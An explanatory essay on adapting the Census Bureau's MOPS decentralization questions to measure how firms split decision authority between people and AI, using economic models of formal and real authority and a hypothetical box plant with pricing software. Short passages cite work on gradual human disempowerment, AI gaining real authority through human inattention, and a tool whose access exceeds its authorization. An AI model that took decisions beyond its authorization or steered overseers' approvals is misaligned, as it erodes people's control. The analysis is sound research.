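# The Management and Organizational Practices Survey as a Template for Measuring AI Decision Rights

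## The survey and the question it might answer about AI

The Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS) is a questionnaire that the US Census Bureau sends to manufacturing plants. Sixteen of its questions cover day-to-day management, including what a plant's managers measure, what targets they set, and whom they promote and dismiss. In a shorter group of questions, each plant reports whether people on site or at the company's headquarters make a few kinds of decisions, such as those about pay rises, investment and prices. Economists use these answers to study how companies divide authority between headquarters and plants. There seems to be no comparable survey of how companies divide authority between people and AI systems, and the MOPS questions are one possible template.

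Suppose a plant in Ohio makes cardboard boxes for a company with its head office in Chicago, and the price of its standard box rises by 4 percent. The plant manager may have raised it after looking at the cost of pulp, or a pricing team in Chicago may have raised it and sent the plant a new list. Or a pricing system may have compared the order book with competitors' prices and changed the figure overnight, with no person deciding that case and the manager learning of it from the invoices. The Census Bureau's form has answers for the plant manager and head office, but not for software. If software set the price, the manager would have to choose one of those two, probably head office if it had bought the software. That answer would be defensible, but the data would not show that software was involved.

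### Where the survey came from

Some factories produce far more than others with the same labour and machinery, and the gap persists for years. Differences in inputs, technology and luck explain only part of it. Management had long been a suspected cause, but there was very little evidence for it. The economist Chad Syverson wrote in 2011 that perhaps no other possible cause had seen "a higher ratio of speculation to actual empirical study". Buffington, Foster and colleagues (2016) quote this remark in their history of the project in *The Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS)*.

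The World Management Survey (WMS), an academic programme that began in 2004, was the most widely cited attempt to supply the evidence. It hires business-school students to interview mid-level managers by telephone for about 45 minutes, in the manager's own language. The interviewer asks 18 open questions and scores each answer from one to five. Managers do not know they are being scored, so they cannot tailor their answers to the scoring, and interviewers do not know the firm's results, so they cannot let those influence the scores. By 2014 the programme had covered more than 11,300 manufacturing organizations in 34 countries. Nick Bloom and John Van Reenen published the first results in 2007, finding that firms that monitored their work closely, set clear targets and rewarded people for meeting them were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive.

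A statistical agency cannot easily hold a 45-minute conversation with every plant in its sample. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the World Bank had already turned the WMS into multiple-choice questions for a survey of ten transition countries in 2008 and 2009. The U.S. Census Bureau used that version as one of its starting points, according to its *Methodological Documentation for the 2010 Management and Organizational Practices Survey*, and spent several months adapting and testing it. Bloom, Van Reenen and Erik Brynjolfsson worked with the agency on the design, and the National Science Foundation paid part of the cost. They wanted to measure how common structured management was in American industry and relate it to productivity and employment growth. To make the second aim possible, they attached the survey to the Annual Survey of Manufactures, which already collected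 each plant's sales, payroll and investment.

The survey's questions about authority draw partly on work by Bloom, Van Reenen and Raffaella Sadun on how firms in different countries delegate, and partly on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson and two colleagues of information technology and the organization of work. The survey therefore reflected an interest in how computers affect the division of authority from the start, although computers at that time were tools for the people listed on the form and were not considered possible decision-makers themselves.

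The survey has had three waves, each named after the year the plants describe. Forms for the 2010 wave went out in April 2011. The 2015 wave followed in May 2016, with new sections on uncertainty and on the use of data in decisions, and the U.S. Census Bureau published the results on 11 April 2017. The bureau published results of the 2021 wave on 26 April 2023, in *New Data on Structured Management Practices for Manufacturing Establishments Now Available* (2023). In *About the Survey*, the bureau describes the 2010 wave as a pilot and says it intends to repeat the survey about every five years, "pending funding".

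### Plants, items and scores

The MOPS counts each establishment separately, even though one company may own dozens of them. An establishment is a single physical location where a company does business, and in this survey it is always a manufacturing plant. Buffington and colleagues report that differences between plants of the same firm account for half of the variation in management practices in the 2010 data. The Census Bureau therefore mailed the form to the plant itself when it had the plant's physical address. Most of the Bureau's business surveys go to the company's business address, which is often the head office.

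An item is a question together with its answer options, and an index is a single number that combines the answers to several items. The management score that the Census Bureau publishes is an index of 16 items. Each item is scored from 0 for the least structured answer to 1 for the most structured, with any answers in between spaced evenly. Counting from the least structured, the *j*-th of *k* answers is worth (*j* − 1)/(*k* − 1), so the second of three is worth 0.5 and the second of four is worth 1/3. A plant's score is the average of its item scores. For example, a plant that earned 1, 0.5 and 1/3 on three items would average 0.61 across them. In the 2021 wave, regional average scores ranged from 0.506 in the Northeast to 0.546 in the South.

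Researchers combine the items on who decides into a decentralization index instead of including them in that score. The index is higher when a company gives its plant managers more authority.

### What official surveys count when they count AI

The main American source on business use of AI is a different Census Bureau product, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). It covers employers of every size outside farming, and its results are published every two weeks. Its core AI question is whether the business used AI in any of its business functions in the past two weeks. In the period ending on 3 May 2026, 19.8 percent of businesses answered yes, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 39.7 percent in the information sector and around 14 percent in retail. TechInformed reported that a July working paper from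 the Bureau of Economic Analysis used the same survey and put the rate for the second quarter of 2026 at just over 21 percent.

About a fifth of American businesses use AI in some business function, but even this simple count depends on how the question is worded. Until the autumn of 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and the rate had climbed to about 10 percent. In November it widened the question to any business function, and the measured rate jumped to 17 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to firms reporting uses in marketing, finance and administration that the old question had left out, rather than to a sudden rise in adoption. A question about authority requires a harder judgement than yes or no, so its designers should expect the answers to be at least as sensitive to wording.

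Adoption rates also depend on the unit counted. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that 22.8 percent of manufacturing plants used AI in 2021. They used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 establishments, probably the 2021 MOPS. Their figure is higher than the rate for all businesses five years later, even though manufacturing lags behind other sectors in the BTOS. This is most likely because the two surveys used different questions and covered different populations. For example, the MOPS leaves out small and medium-sized companies with a single site.

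None of these figures measures what the AI may decide. A firm that uses a chatbot to tidy its emails counts the same as one whose software sets all its prices. The Census Bureau has twice added a longer AI supplement to the BTOS, with questions that come closer to measuring this but still don't. *Proposed Supplement Questions*, the draft for the first supplement, lists eighteen technologies from which businesses select those they use. The list includes "decision management systems", but there is no follow-up question on which decisions such a system manages or whether anyone has to approve them. Businesses also report whether AI replaced workers' tasks or supported them, and those that replaced tasks report whether the number was small, moderate or large.

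The second supplement ran from November 2025 to February 2026 and covered 15 business functions, along with training, workflow changes and new investment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66 percent of the firms using AI did so only to augment tasks. Among the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. These figures don't show that people are still in charge nearly everywhere, because replacing a task is different from taking over a decision. A camera that counts bottles replaces a worker but decides almost nothing. If a busy manager approves a pricing tool's suggestions without reading them, the tool in practice sets the prices, even though it is nominally there to support the manager.

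The MOPS has come close to including a question on AI decision rights. For the 2021 wave, the U.S. Census Bureau (2021) planned to add nine questions on "frontier uses of data to inform artificial intelligence" and to keep an older one about who decides what data the plant collects. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Methodology*, the finished form had a section on data, decision making and artificial intelligence next to the section on organization. An analyst can therefore compare plants' use of AI with how they split authority between plant and headquarters. A correlation would show whether plants with AI are more or less centralized, but not what share of decisions the AI makes.

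### Why anyone wants the missing figure

One motive for measuring AI decision rights is concern about AI's long-run effects. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that human influence could shrink as AI takes over economic roles. Adoption rates are a poor test of that argument because a company may use AI in every department while people still make every decision, or use it in only one place and let it make an important decision there.

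Companies that build AI already face the same difficulty. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, written for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) discuss the handover of AI research to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. They object that the usual statistics, such as the share of code that AI writes, measure the quantity of work and are close to their maximum. Anthropic puts its own share above 90 percent. AI has taken over much less of the decision-making. Public evidence suggests that people at these companies still set the general direction of research and approve the consequential steps, such as releasing a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect that to change soon, and they want governments to have a consistent measure before it does, since each company now chooses what to disclose and how to measure it.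 Their forecast is open to dispute, but their objection to the statistics does not depend on it and applies equally to other businesses, such as box factories.

Economists have a separate interest, in productivity and in how firms organize themselves. A long line of theory holds that a firm's performance depends on who has the right to make which decisions. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) traces this theory from Herbert Simon in the 1940s to Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in 1997, and notes that most of it predates modern AI and does not allow for machines as decision-makers. Newer theory does. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites a model in which an employer may refuse to delegate to an AI system even when it is more accurate than the employee, because an employee whose judgement no longer counts will stop putting effort into it. Data on which firms have bought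 AI software cannot show whether real firms behave this way.

### The question, and who has tried to answer it

The MOPS items record, decision by decision, how authority is divided between people at the plant and people at headquarters. They might be adapted to record how it is divided between people and machines. Asking "Does this business use AI?" is rather like asking whether a plant's company has a head office. A yes is useful, but it doesn't show what the head office controls. The MOPS asks about particular decisions and offers a graded set of answers, from "only at headquarters" to "only at this establishment", and tens of thousands of plants have been able to complete it.

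The swap may not be like for like. Headquarters and the plant manager are both people, or groups of people, and a respondent knows what it means for either to make a decision. A pricing system pursues a goal and works within limits that people set, and those people may be at the plant, at headquarters or at a software vendor. In the invented box company, it could be true both that the software changed the price and that Chicago decided to let it.

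A search found no published work that rewrites the MOPS items for AI or tests such a rewrite on real plants, though some may exist. Several related projects take other approaches. Pistillo and colleagues propose measures that would cover a few AI companies, through disclosures to government rather than a survey of businesses. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much decision authority people give to AI in 1.5 million conversations that 6,304 users in the United States and India had with ChatGPT and Gemini. These users were consumers with money questions, who mostly wanted information or help in forming a judgement and rarely let the AI carry out a transaction.

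*From Automation to Augmentation* is closest in spirit because it studies the firm. It proposes to measure how firms allocate decisions between workers and AI, using signs such as whether frontline workers may act on an AI recommendation without asking, whether the output goes to the worker or to a supervisor, and whether the firm has a procedure for cases where a worker's judgment differs from the AI's output. Those signs mostly concern which person gets to use the AI's advice. They would capture little about the Ohio plant, where the manager was never offered any advice and read the new price on an invoice.

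## What a decision right is, and whether an AI system can hold one

The pricing system at the box company changed a price, but it may not have held the right to make that decision. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) defines a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action". Whoever holds one has power, which Jensen and Meckling take to mean that the holder's decisions are carried out. They use the word "right" without moral content, so a plant manager can have the right to dismiss people whether or not anyone thinks she should.

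Ownership goes further than this, because an owner can also sell the right and keep the money. A machine operator may run and maintain the company's machine but may not sell it and keep the proceeds. Jensen and Meckling regard that restriction as a basic difference between a firm and a market. In a market, people who know how to use something tend to buy it from people who don't. A firm has no comparable way to move decision rights, so managers have to assign them. In principle the board and the chief executive hold every decision right, and they delegate them through job descriptions, budgets, committee seats and custom. These rights can be broad or narrow. For example, a manager with a lump-sum budget may give up a forklift to pay for overtime, but one with a line-by-line budget may not.

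Who should hold a decision right depends mostly on knowledge. Some knowledge, such as the quirks of one machine, is hard to pass on, and a company makes fewer ignorant mistakes if it leaves the decision to the people who have it. But it also loses more when those people pursue their own ends. Jensen and Meckling put the best level for a decision where the combined cost of mistakes and self-interest is lowest. Better information technology can move that level up or down. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used it to direct shops hour by hour from headquarters, whereas J.C. Penney used satellite television to let store managers choose their own stock.

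A decision right is the recognised power to settle a given kind of question for an organization. A clerk who can change prices only because the file is unlocked has no decision right over prices, since the organization hasn't recognised that power. A manager may have the right to set overtime but not to decide on investment, which is why the MOPS asks about each kind of decision separately.

### One hire in four steps

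Even a single decision may pass through several hands. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide the process into four steps:

- initiation, in which someone generates a proposal;
- ratification, in which someone chooses which proposals will go ahead;
- implementation, in which someone carries out the approved proposal;
- monitoring, in which someone measures how well the decision-makers did and rewards them accordingly.

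Suppose the box plant needs a maintenance technician and 60 people apply. With no AI involved, the maintenance supervisor reads the applications and proposes a candidate, the plant manager approves, and a clerk sends the offer. At the end of the year, an operations director in Chicago looks at how the supervisor's hires have turned out and sets the supervisor's bonus.

If an AI system handles initiation, it reads the 60 applications and gives the manager three names. She chooses which of the three to hire, but the system has already ruled out the other 57 applicants. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain control in practice even if managers keep final sign-off.

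The system has a veto at ratification. The supervisor proposes a candidate, and the system checks the candidate's licence, the pay band and a forecast of how long the candidate will stay, then approves or blocks the offer. It cannot choose the technician, but if no person reviews its refusals, they are final.

An AI system at the implementation stage may do more work but have less authority. It drafts the offer, books the medical exam and sets up the payroll record for someone the supervisor and manager have already chosen. The exception is when they left something open. If the manager approved "a technician at the going rate" and the software picked the figure, the software made a decision about pay while carrying out a decision about hiring.

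In Fama and Jensen's scheme, monitoring means judging the people who make decisions. An AI system that monitored hiring would score a supervisor on how his past hires have worked out, and the score would affect his bonus. The system would have no say in the current hire, but a supervisor who learns which kind of candidate improves his score will probably propose more of that kind.

Fama and Jensen group initiation with implementation as "decision management", and ratification with monitoring as "decision control". They expect organizations to give the two to different people wherever the decision-makers don't bear most of the financial consequences, because otherwise a manager could propose and approve whatever suited him. Auditors apply the same principle when they recommend that the person who sends out bills should not record the payments. An AI system that proposes hiring a technician,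 approves the hire and sends the offer combines the roles Fama and Jensen would separate. Their reason for the separation is weaker for software, which has no relatives to favor. But a model that overrates graduates of one training college would probably overrate them again when approving the hire, and no one would catch the mistake.

### Formal and real authority

A person who approves every hire may still control very few of them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents the standard economic model of this distinction. Formal authority is the right to decide, including the right to overrule whoever decided. Real authority is effective control over what is decided. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board and may in turn approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

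In the model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) can carry out one project or none. The projects look alike at the start, and at least one would be a disaster for each of them, so neither wants to choose blindly. The principal's favourite project earns her *B*. The agent's favourite earns her α*B*, where α is above 0 and no higher than 1. The closer α is to 1, the less she loses when his favourite is chosen. Each can spend effort investigating, which reveals what all the projects are worth with probability *E* for the principal and *e* for the agent.

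When the principal has kept formal authority, there are three possible outcomes:

- She knows what the projects are worth and picks her own favourite. This happens with probability *E*.
- She doesn't know but the agent does. She approves his proposal, because α*B* is better than nothing and a guess might be ruinous. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.
- Neither knows, and nothing happens.

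The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although the principal could have overruled him every time.

For example, the agent could be a pricing tool and the principal a plant manager. If she investigates closely enough to form her own view of one price in five (*E* = 0.2), and the tool has a sound proposal nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9), the tool has real authority with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If she then takes on a second plant and has time to investigate only one price in twenty, *E* falls to 0.05 and the probability rises to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Out of 1,000 prices, the number she settles on her own judgement falls from 200 to 50, and the number the tool settles rises from 720 to 855. The formal rule has not changed, and her approval appears on the record in both cases.

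A human agent would gain even more. In Aghion and Tirole's model, *e* rises as *E* falls, because investigating is more worthwhile when the boss is less likely to overrule the result. They count this extra initiative as a benefit of inattention and show that the best-run firm in their model always overloads its managers a little. A pricing tool doesn't work harder when nobody is checking, so the company saves some of the manager's time but gets no extra initiative in return for the control it has lost.

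Urgency has much the same effect as overload. If a product will soon be obsolete, time spent checking a proposal reduces profit, so the boss checks briefly or not at all. Software that proposes thousands of prices, each good for a day, would create both conditions. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reaches a related result for AI advice, that a rational person may accept a recommendation even when her own answer would be more accurate, if working it out takes more effort than the improvement is worth. The Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a set of slides by the economist Joshua Gans, already used the phrase "real machine authority" for control that machines gain through human inattention.

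Some decisions take effect before anyone approves them, like the overnight price rise in Ohio. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement contingent delegation. The agent goes ahead without permission, and the principal can reverse the decision afterwards at a cost. She will do so only if the mistake costs more than the reversal. If undoing a price costs $2,000 in reissued invoices and apologies, a sensible manager will leave a $500 mistake alone and correct a $10,000 one. So the manager may have disagreed with a price even if nobody reversed it.

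This makes real authority hard to measure, as Aghion and Tirole admit. They suggest using questionnaires, checking whom the decisions benefit, finding out whom people in the organization try to win over, and counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates. They warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, because a subordinate won't propose something he knows will fail. Software logs would make the counting easier, but the count would still need correcting, because a tool that its developers had tuned on past approvals might stop proposing prices managers used to refuse.

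### Why the better predictor may not get authority

So far a person has made the final decision. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study an employer who can give that authority to either a human employee or an AI system. *From Automation to Augmentation* cites their model for the claim that an employer may refuse to delegate to an AI system that is more accurate than the employee.

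They keep most of Aghion and Tirole's set-up, but the AI takes over the employer's investigating. With probability *E*, it learns what the projects are worth, without effort, and everyone knows how reliable it is. When it does learn, it picks the employer's favourite project. The employee still has to work to find anything out. His own favourite project is worth *b* to him, and the employer's favourite is worth only β*b*, where β is also between 0 and 1. Whichever of the two does not make the final decision can report what it has found, and the other can check the report.

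If the employee makes the final decision, the employer expects to earn *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*, because the employee chooses his own favourite when he has found it and otherwise follows the AI. If the AI makes the final decision, the employer expects to earn *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, because the employee's findings count only when the AI has found nothing.

If the employee's effort *e* were fixed, the AI should often have the last word. But the employee chooses how hard to work, and he stops when a little more effort would burden him as much as it benefits him. That extra benefit is (1 − *E*β)*b* when he has the last word and (1 − *E*)*b* when the AI has it. The second is smaller whenever β is below 1, so he works less hard under the AI, and Athey and her co-authors compare him to a driver who falls asleep at the wheel.

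An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose *B* is 100, *b* is 1, α is 0.95 and β is 0.5, the AI finds the best project 70 percent of the time, and effort reduces the employee's payoff by *e*²/2. The employee will find out what the projects are worth 65 percent of the time if he makes the final decision, but only 30 percent if he doesn't.

| Who has the last word | AI succeeds | Employee succeeds | Employer's expected profit |
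|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 70% | 65% | 0.65 × 95 + 0.35 × 70 = 86.25 |
| AI system | 70% | 30% | 70 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 95 = 78.55 |

The AI succeeds more often than the employee under either arrangement, and its choices suit the employer better. Yet the employer earns more by giving the employee the last word, because without it he puts in less than half as much effort. If he is less trustworthy, with α below about 0.81 and the other numbers unchanged, the AI should have the last word. With α at 0.95, the AI should have it only if its success rate is at least about 94 percent. In general, when α is greater than *E*, the AI should decide only if (1 − *E*)/(1 − *E*/α) is at least as large as the ratio of the employee's effort with authority to his effort without it. When α is no greater than *E*, the AI should always decide.

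The model also implies that an employer may want a worse AI than she could have. When the AI has authority, an unreliable system keeps the employee putting in effort. When the employee has authority, a system biased towards options he dislikes, which the paper calls "antagonistic AI", gives him a reason to find something better before anyone follows its recommendation. How far this applies to real firms depends on how strongly people's effort responds, which the model takes as given. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a related model in a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters.

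"AI authority" here keeps the decision at the top, because the AI has the same objective as the employer. Her profit has the same formula as in Aghion and Tirole's case of a boss who keeps formal authority, except that nothing is deducted for her own investigation. If the box company's software also shared headquarters' objective, the Ohio manager would have good reason to tick "headquarters" for a price that Chicago's software had set. This would be less true if the vendor had built the tool to maximize sales and Chicago wanted profit. The tool would then be more like Aghion and Tirole's subordinate, with an objective that differs from the boss's and an α below 1.

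### Advice, automation and autonomy

People often describe AI at work in terms that suggest authority but refer to something else, such as advice, which has no effect until somebody adopts it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* builds its model on the distinction between what the AI recommends and how much authority the recommendation should receive. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly defines authority by who may turn a recommendation into a consequential decision. It adds that a person's approval is substantive only if she can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and overrule the recommendation in practice.

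Automating a task, as the bottle-counting camera does, doesn't necessarily take a decision away from anyone. A system can also take over a decision while some of the work stays manual. If a system picks each customer's credit limit and a clerk types the figure into the accounts by hand, the clerk has no say in the limit.

Autonomy is how far a system can act without a person's involvement, and researchers have devised scales to grade it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, contrasts traditional decision-support systems, which mainly recommend, with agentic systems that interpret objectives, initiate actions and carry them out. A company could hand more decisions to a more autonomous system, but it may not have done so. A warehouse robot might find its way around all day without help but have no authority over what the warehouse stocks, while a much simpler program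 could be approving every refund.

A system's technical access may also exceed its authorization, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. If someone gave the box company's pricing tool the wrong login and it could therefore change suppliers' payment terms, it would have the ability to make that decision but not the right. A survey item that asked what the software "can do" would confuse the two.

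### Whether software has the standing to hold a right

A lawyer might object that "right" is the wrong word, because a pricing system cannot own property, sign a contract in its own name or go to court. Jensen and Meckling's account gives this objection some support, because it traces decision rights to the police powers of the state. By their definition, an entity has the right to take an action with an object if the state will help ensure that it can, and no state will defend a pricing system's claim to set the price of a box. Software also gains nothing from a good price and loses nothing from a bad one, so a company cannot steer it with bonuses and the threat of dismissal.

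Requiring legal standing would rule out the plant manager as well. If Chicago overrules her price, she can't normally ask a court to restore it. Jensen and Meckling themselves describe the assignment and enforcement of decision rights inside organizations as a matter of policy and practice, within limits set by law and custom. The state protects the company's power to price its boxes, but the company's rules determine who sets the price. The MOPS already credits decisions to "headquarters" and "this establishment", although a plant usually has no legal standing of its own.

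An AI system's lack of interests is a more serious difference, but it affects why a company delegates and how it keeps control afterwards, not whether the AI can hold a decision right. A decision can take effect even if the decision-maker wants nothing. In their model, Athey and her co-authors can give the AI the last word without assuming that it has desires or exerts effort.

A survey can therefore set aside the legal question and record whose output becomes the final decision. If the pricing system set the price on an invoice and no person decided that case, the company has delegated that decision to AI. In this limited sense, an AI system can hold a decision right much as a plant manager does, within limits that others set and until they revoke it.

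This reply omits who may overrule the system, so two plants could give the same answer even though one manager can reverse a price in a minute and the other has to petition headquarters in Chicago. It also omits whose purposes the decision serves. When headquarters hands pricing to a plant, the decision moves to people with their own knowledge and aims. If pricing goes to software instead, the decision may still serve headquarters' aims or may partly serve the vendor's, and the answer "software" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

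An analyst who knows only whose output settled the price also cannot tell who is responsible for it. Aghion and Tirole noted in 1997 that legal specialists increasingly wanted liability to take account of real authority, so that a parent company overseeing only a few subsidiaries would bear more of the blame for what they did than one overseeing many. Software cannot pay damages, so some person or company must answer for its decisions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that this may be the person who approved an outcome without meaningful control over it.

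It is also not always clear whose output it was. A spreadsheet that reorders pulp whenever stock falls below 200 tonnes acts without a person deciding each case, but the person who chose 200 tonnes arguably decided all the cases in advance. A trained pricing model is harder to classify, because people chose its goal and limits without knowing what price it would set on a given night. If a manager clicks "approve" on a price she hasn't looked at, she can truthfully report that she settled it, because she had the formal authority. By Aghion and Tirole's definition, however, the system had the real authority. A single question about who settled the price can record only one of those answers.

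## How the two surveys measure decentralization, and how reliable the answers are

The WMS and the MOPS both measure decentralization, the extent to which a company leaves decisions to its plant managers rather than to headquarters. In the WMS, an interviewer talks with the plant manager and scores the conversation, whereas in the MOPS someone at the plant ticks boxes on a form. Only the WMS allows follow-up questions, such as asking a manager who says a decision is hers how often headquarters has overruled her. The method affects which kind of authority the answers reflect and how far an analyst can trust them.

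### Four decisions by telephone

*The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) measured decentralization in almost 4,000 firms across 12 countries, using WMS interviews from the summer of 2006. Interviewers asked plant managers about four decisions: capital investment, hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. They usually covered one plant per firm, and the researchers assumed it was typical of the firm's other plants. The researchers excluded the 4.9 percent of interviews in which the plant manager was also the chief executive, because there is no delegation to measure when one person holds both jobs. They kept plants that only shared a site with headquarters.

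For capital investment, the interviewer wrote down the largest sum the plant could spend without asking headquarters first. The researchers converted these sums into dollars at rates that allow for price differences between countries. For the other three decisions, the interviewer gave a score from 1 (all authority at headquarters) to 5 (all authority at the plant). The World Management Survey's *2010 Manufacturing Survey Instrument* (2010), the interviewers' script for a later wave, defines scores of 1, 3 and 5.

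| Decision | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a permanent shopfloor worker | The plant has no authority, even to replace someone | Headquarters must sign off, and does so 80 to 90 percent of the time | The plant has complete authority |
| Introducing a new product | Headquarters takes every decision | The plant and headquarters decide jointly | The plant takes every decision |
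| Sales and marketing | Headquarters does all of it | The plant and headquarters split the decisions | The plant runs all of it |

Interviewers following the same script must check any reported spending limit of zero by asking whether the plant could buy a new computer.

Interviewers can also give a 2 or a 4, and they keep talking until they are confident of the score. Bloom and colleagues give the example of a manager who says that hiring is her decision but that headquarters has to sign off. The interviewer then asks how often headquarters agrees. The plant scores 4 if headquarters has never refused and 3 if it agrees about 80 percent of the time. Headquarters has the same formal authority in both cases, so the extra point is for the plant's real authority. The self-censorship that Aghion and Tirole warned of could distort the answer, since a manager may propose only people she expects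 headquarters to accept.

The other two questions measure real authority less closely. The product question in the 2010 script is nearly multiple choice, since the interviewer asks whether decisions on new products take place "at the plant, at the CHQ [central headquarters] or at both". The marketing question is about how much of the work "is carried out at the plant level", but a plant might carry out a lot of marketing that headquarters designed. A score of 3 also means something different for each decision: a modest refusal rate in hiring, a joint decision on products and a division of labour in marketing.

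Some interviewers can score more strictly than others on a five-point scale. To limit this, the interviewers had three days of training, in which they all scored the same role-played interviews and compared results. They then met every Friday to settle problems of interpretation. Each conducted 85 interviews on average, enough for the researchers to estimate how generously each one scored and adjust for the differences.

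Three of the answers are scores and the fourth is a sum of money, so the researchers could not simply average them. They first converted each answer into a z-score, which is its distance from the sample average in standard deviations:

*z* = (answer − average answer) / standard deviation

If the average hiring score is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, a plant with a 4 has a z-score of 1. The decentralization index is the unweighted average of a plant's four z-scores.

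### The items on the form

The MOPS covers the same four areas and adds pay and prices. Its items on organization are numbered 17 to 23 in the U.S. Census Bureau's *2015 Management and Organizational Practices Survey* (2015), a December 2015 draft of the form.

Item 17 is a filter: "Was the headquarters for this company at the same location as this establishment?" Plants that answer yes for both 2010 and 2015 skip the other six questions, so the survey collects nothing on the division of authority at a company whose only plant is also its head office. In the 2010 wave, the filter cut the sample for *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2017) by almost half, from 37,177 responses to about 20,000 plants.

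The next five items are about where the company made certain decisions for the plant:

- item 18, on "hiring permanent full-time employees";
- item 19, on giving an employee "a pay increase of at least 10%";
- item 20, on "new product introductions";
- item 21, on "product pricing";
- item 22, on "advertising decisions for products".

The respondent ticks one box for 2010 and one for 2015. The choices are "only at this establishment", "only at headquarters", "both at this establishment and at headquarters", and "other (please specify)".

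The Ohio manager whose software raised the price of a box does not have to choose between the plant and headquarters, because she could write "pricing software" under "other". But nothing on the form would prompt her to write that, and software is an odd answer to a question about where decisions are made. The write-in option seems more useful to a plant that reports to a regional office.

These items record where a decision is made, but not who makes it. If a price is set at the plant, the right answer is "only at this establishment", whether a sales clerk or the plant manager set it. Economists treat the answer as a measure of the plant manager's authority. That is reasonable if she is in charge of everyone on the site, but the form doesn't record whether she is.

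Item 19 covers only large pay rises. A plant manager who can give anyone 5 percent but needs permission for 10 should answer "only at headquarters" or "both", so her authority to give smaller rises won't appear in the data. The threshold does make the question precise, though. Item 18 covers all permanent full-time employees, including engineers and managers, whereas its WMS counterpart covers only shopfloor workers.

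Item 23 asks how much the plant could spend on a capital asset "without prior authorization from headquarters". The five answer bands divide at $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, so a plant that can spend $12,000 gives the same answer as one that can spend $90,000. Large plants buy more expensive machines and tend to have higher limits whatever their company's attitude to delegation. Aghion and colleagues cite this as one reason to account for size in their comparisons.

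Items 18 to 22 also cover where decisions "were made" in practice, whereas item 23 covers what the plant "could" spend, meaning what it was permitted to spend. A plant manager who had the right to set prices in 2015 but followed headquarters' suggestions all year could justify answering item 21 with either the plant or headquarters.

For the 2021 wave, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Information for Respondents* directs plants to an online portal and reminds them that the law requires a reply. The form again had a section on organization. Researchers should check that its wording and answer options match those of earlier waves before comparing results. A change in either could shift the replies on authority, as new wording did with the Census Bureau's count of businesses that use AI.

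### Items about who decides

Item 26, in the section on data, begins with "who" instead of "where". The respondent reports who chose what type of data the plant collects, ticking all that apply: managers at the plant, managers at headquarters or other plants, production workers, engineers, customers, and "government regulations or agencies". Plants that share a site with headquarters answer this item too, because the filter sends them to a point before it.

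The last answer is unusual because it names a regulation rather than a person or a place, so the Census Bureau already accepts that a respondent may trace a decision to a rule. But the item records only who took part in a decision, not who made the final decision. If a plant ticks "engineers" and "managers at headquarters", the engineers may have chosen the data with headquarters' approval, or each group may have chosen some of it.

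The 2010 form also had a question of this type about who allocated tasks to production workers. Buffington and colleagues, in their account of how the Census Bureau tested the survey, report that it "did not perform well in the field" and that the bureau dropped it for 2015. They don't explain what went wrong. In testing, some people had been unsure whom the word "workers" covered, so the bureau had changed the wording to "production workers", but this evidently didn't fix the question.

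The WMS has a comparable pair of questions about managers and workers, one on who allocates tasks within teams and the other on who sets the pace of work on the shopfloor. Both have five graded answers, from managers making all the decisions to workers making all of them, with "about equal" in the middle. This scale can distinguish a group that makes most of the decisions from one that makes half, which the MOPS items can't do. The question on pace has a sixth answer, that customer demand determines it. Like the regulations answer in item 26, this covers cases where nobody in the plant decides.

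### One plant's score

The simplest way to turn the MOPS answers into an index is to score each from 0 to 1, as the Census Bureau does for its management items. "Only at headquarters" scores 0, "both" scores 0.5 and "only at this establishment" scores 1. The five spending bands score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Suppose the box company has a second plant, in Indiana, that does its own hiring. It shares decisions on prices and large pay rises with headquarters, leaves new products and advertising to headquarters, and can spend up to $50,000 on equipment without approval. Its six scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.42.

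This method is easy to follow, but economists have published a different one. Aghion and colleagues code the three places as 1, 2 and 3 and the spending bands as 1 to 5. They convert each item into a z-score, average the six, and convert that average into a z-score. The table applies their method to the Indiana plant, up to the averaging step, using invented sample averages and standard deviations.

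| Item | Indiana's answer | Score from 0 to 1 | Published code | Sample average (standard deviation) | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Only at this establishment | 1 | 3 | 2.6 (0.5) | 0.8 |
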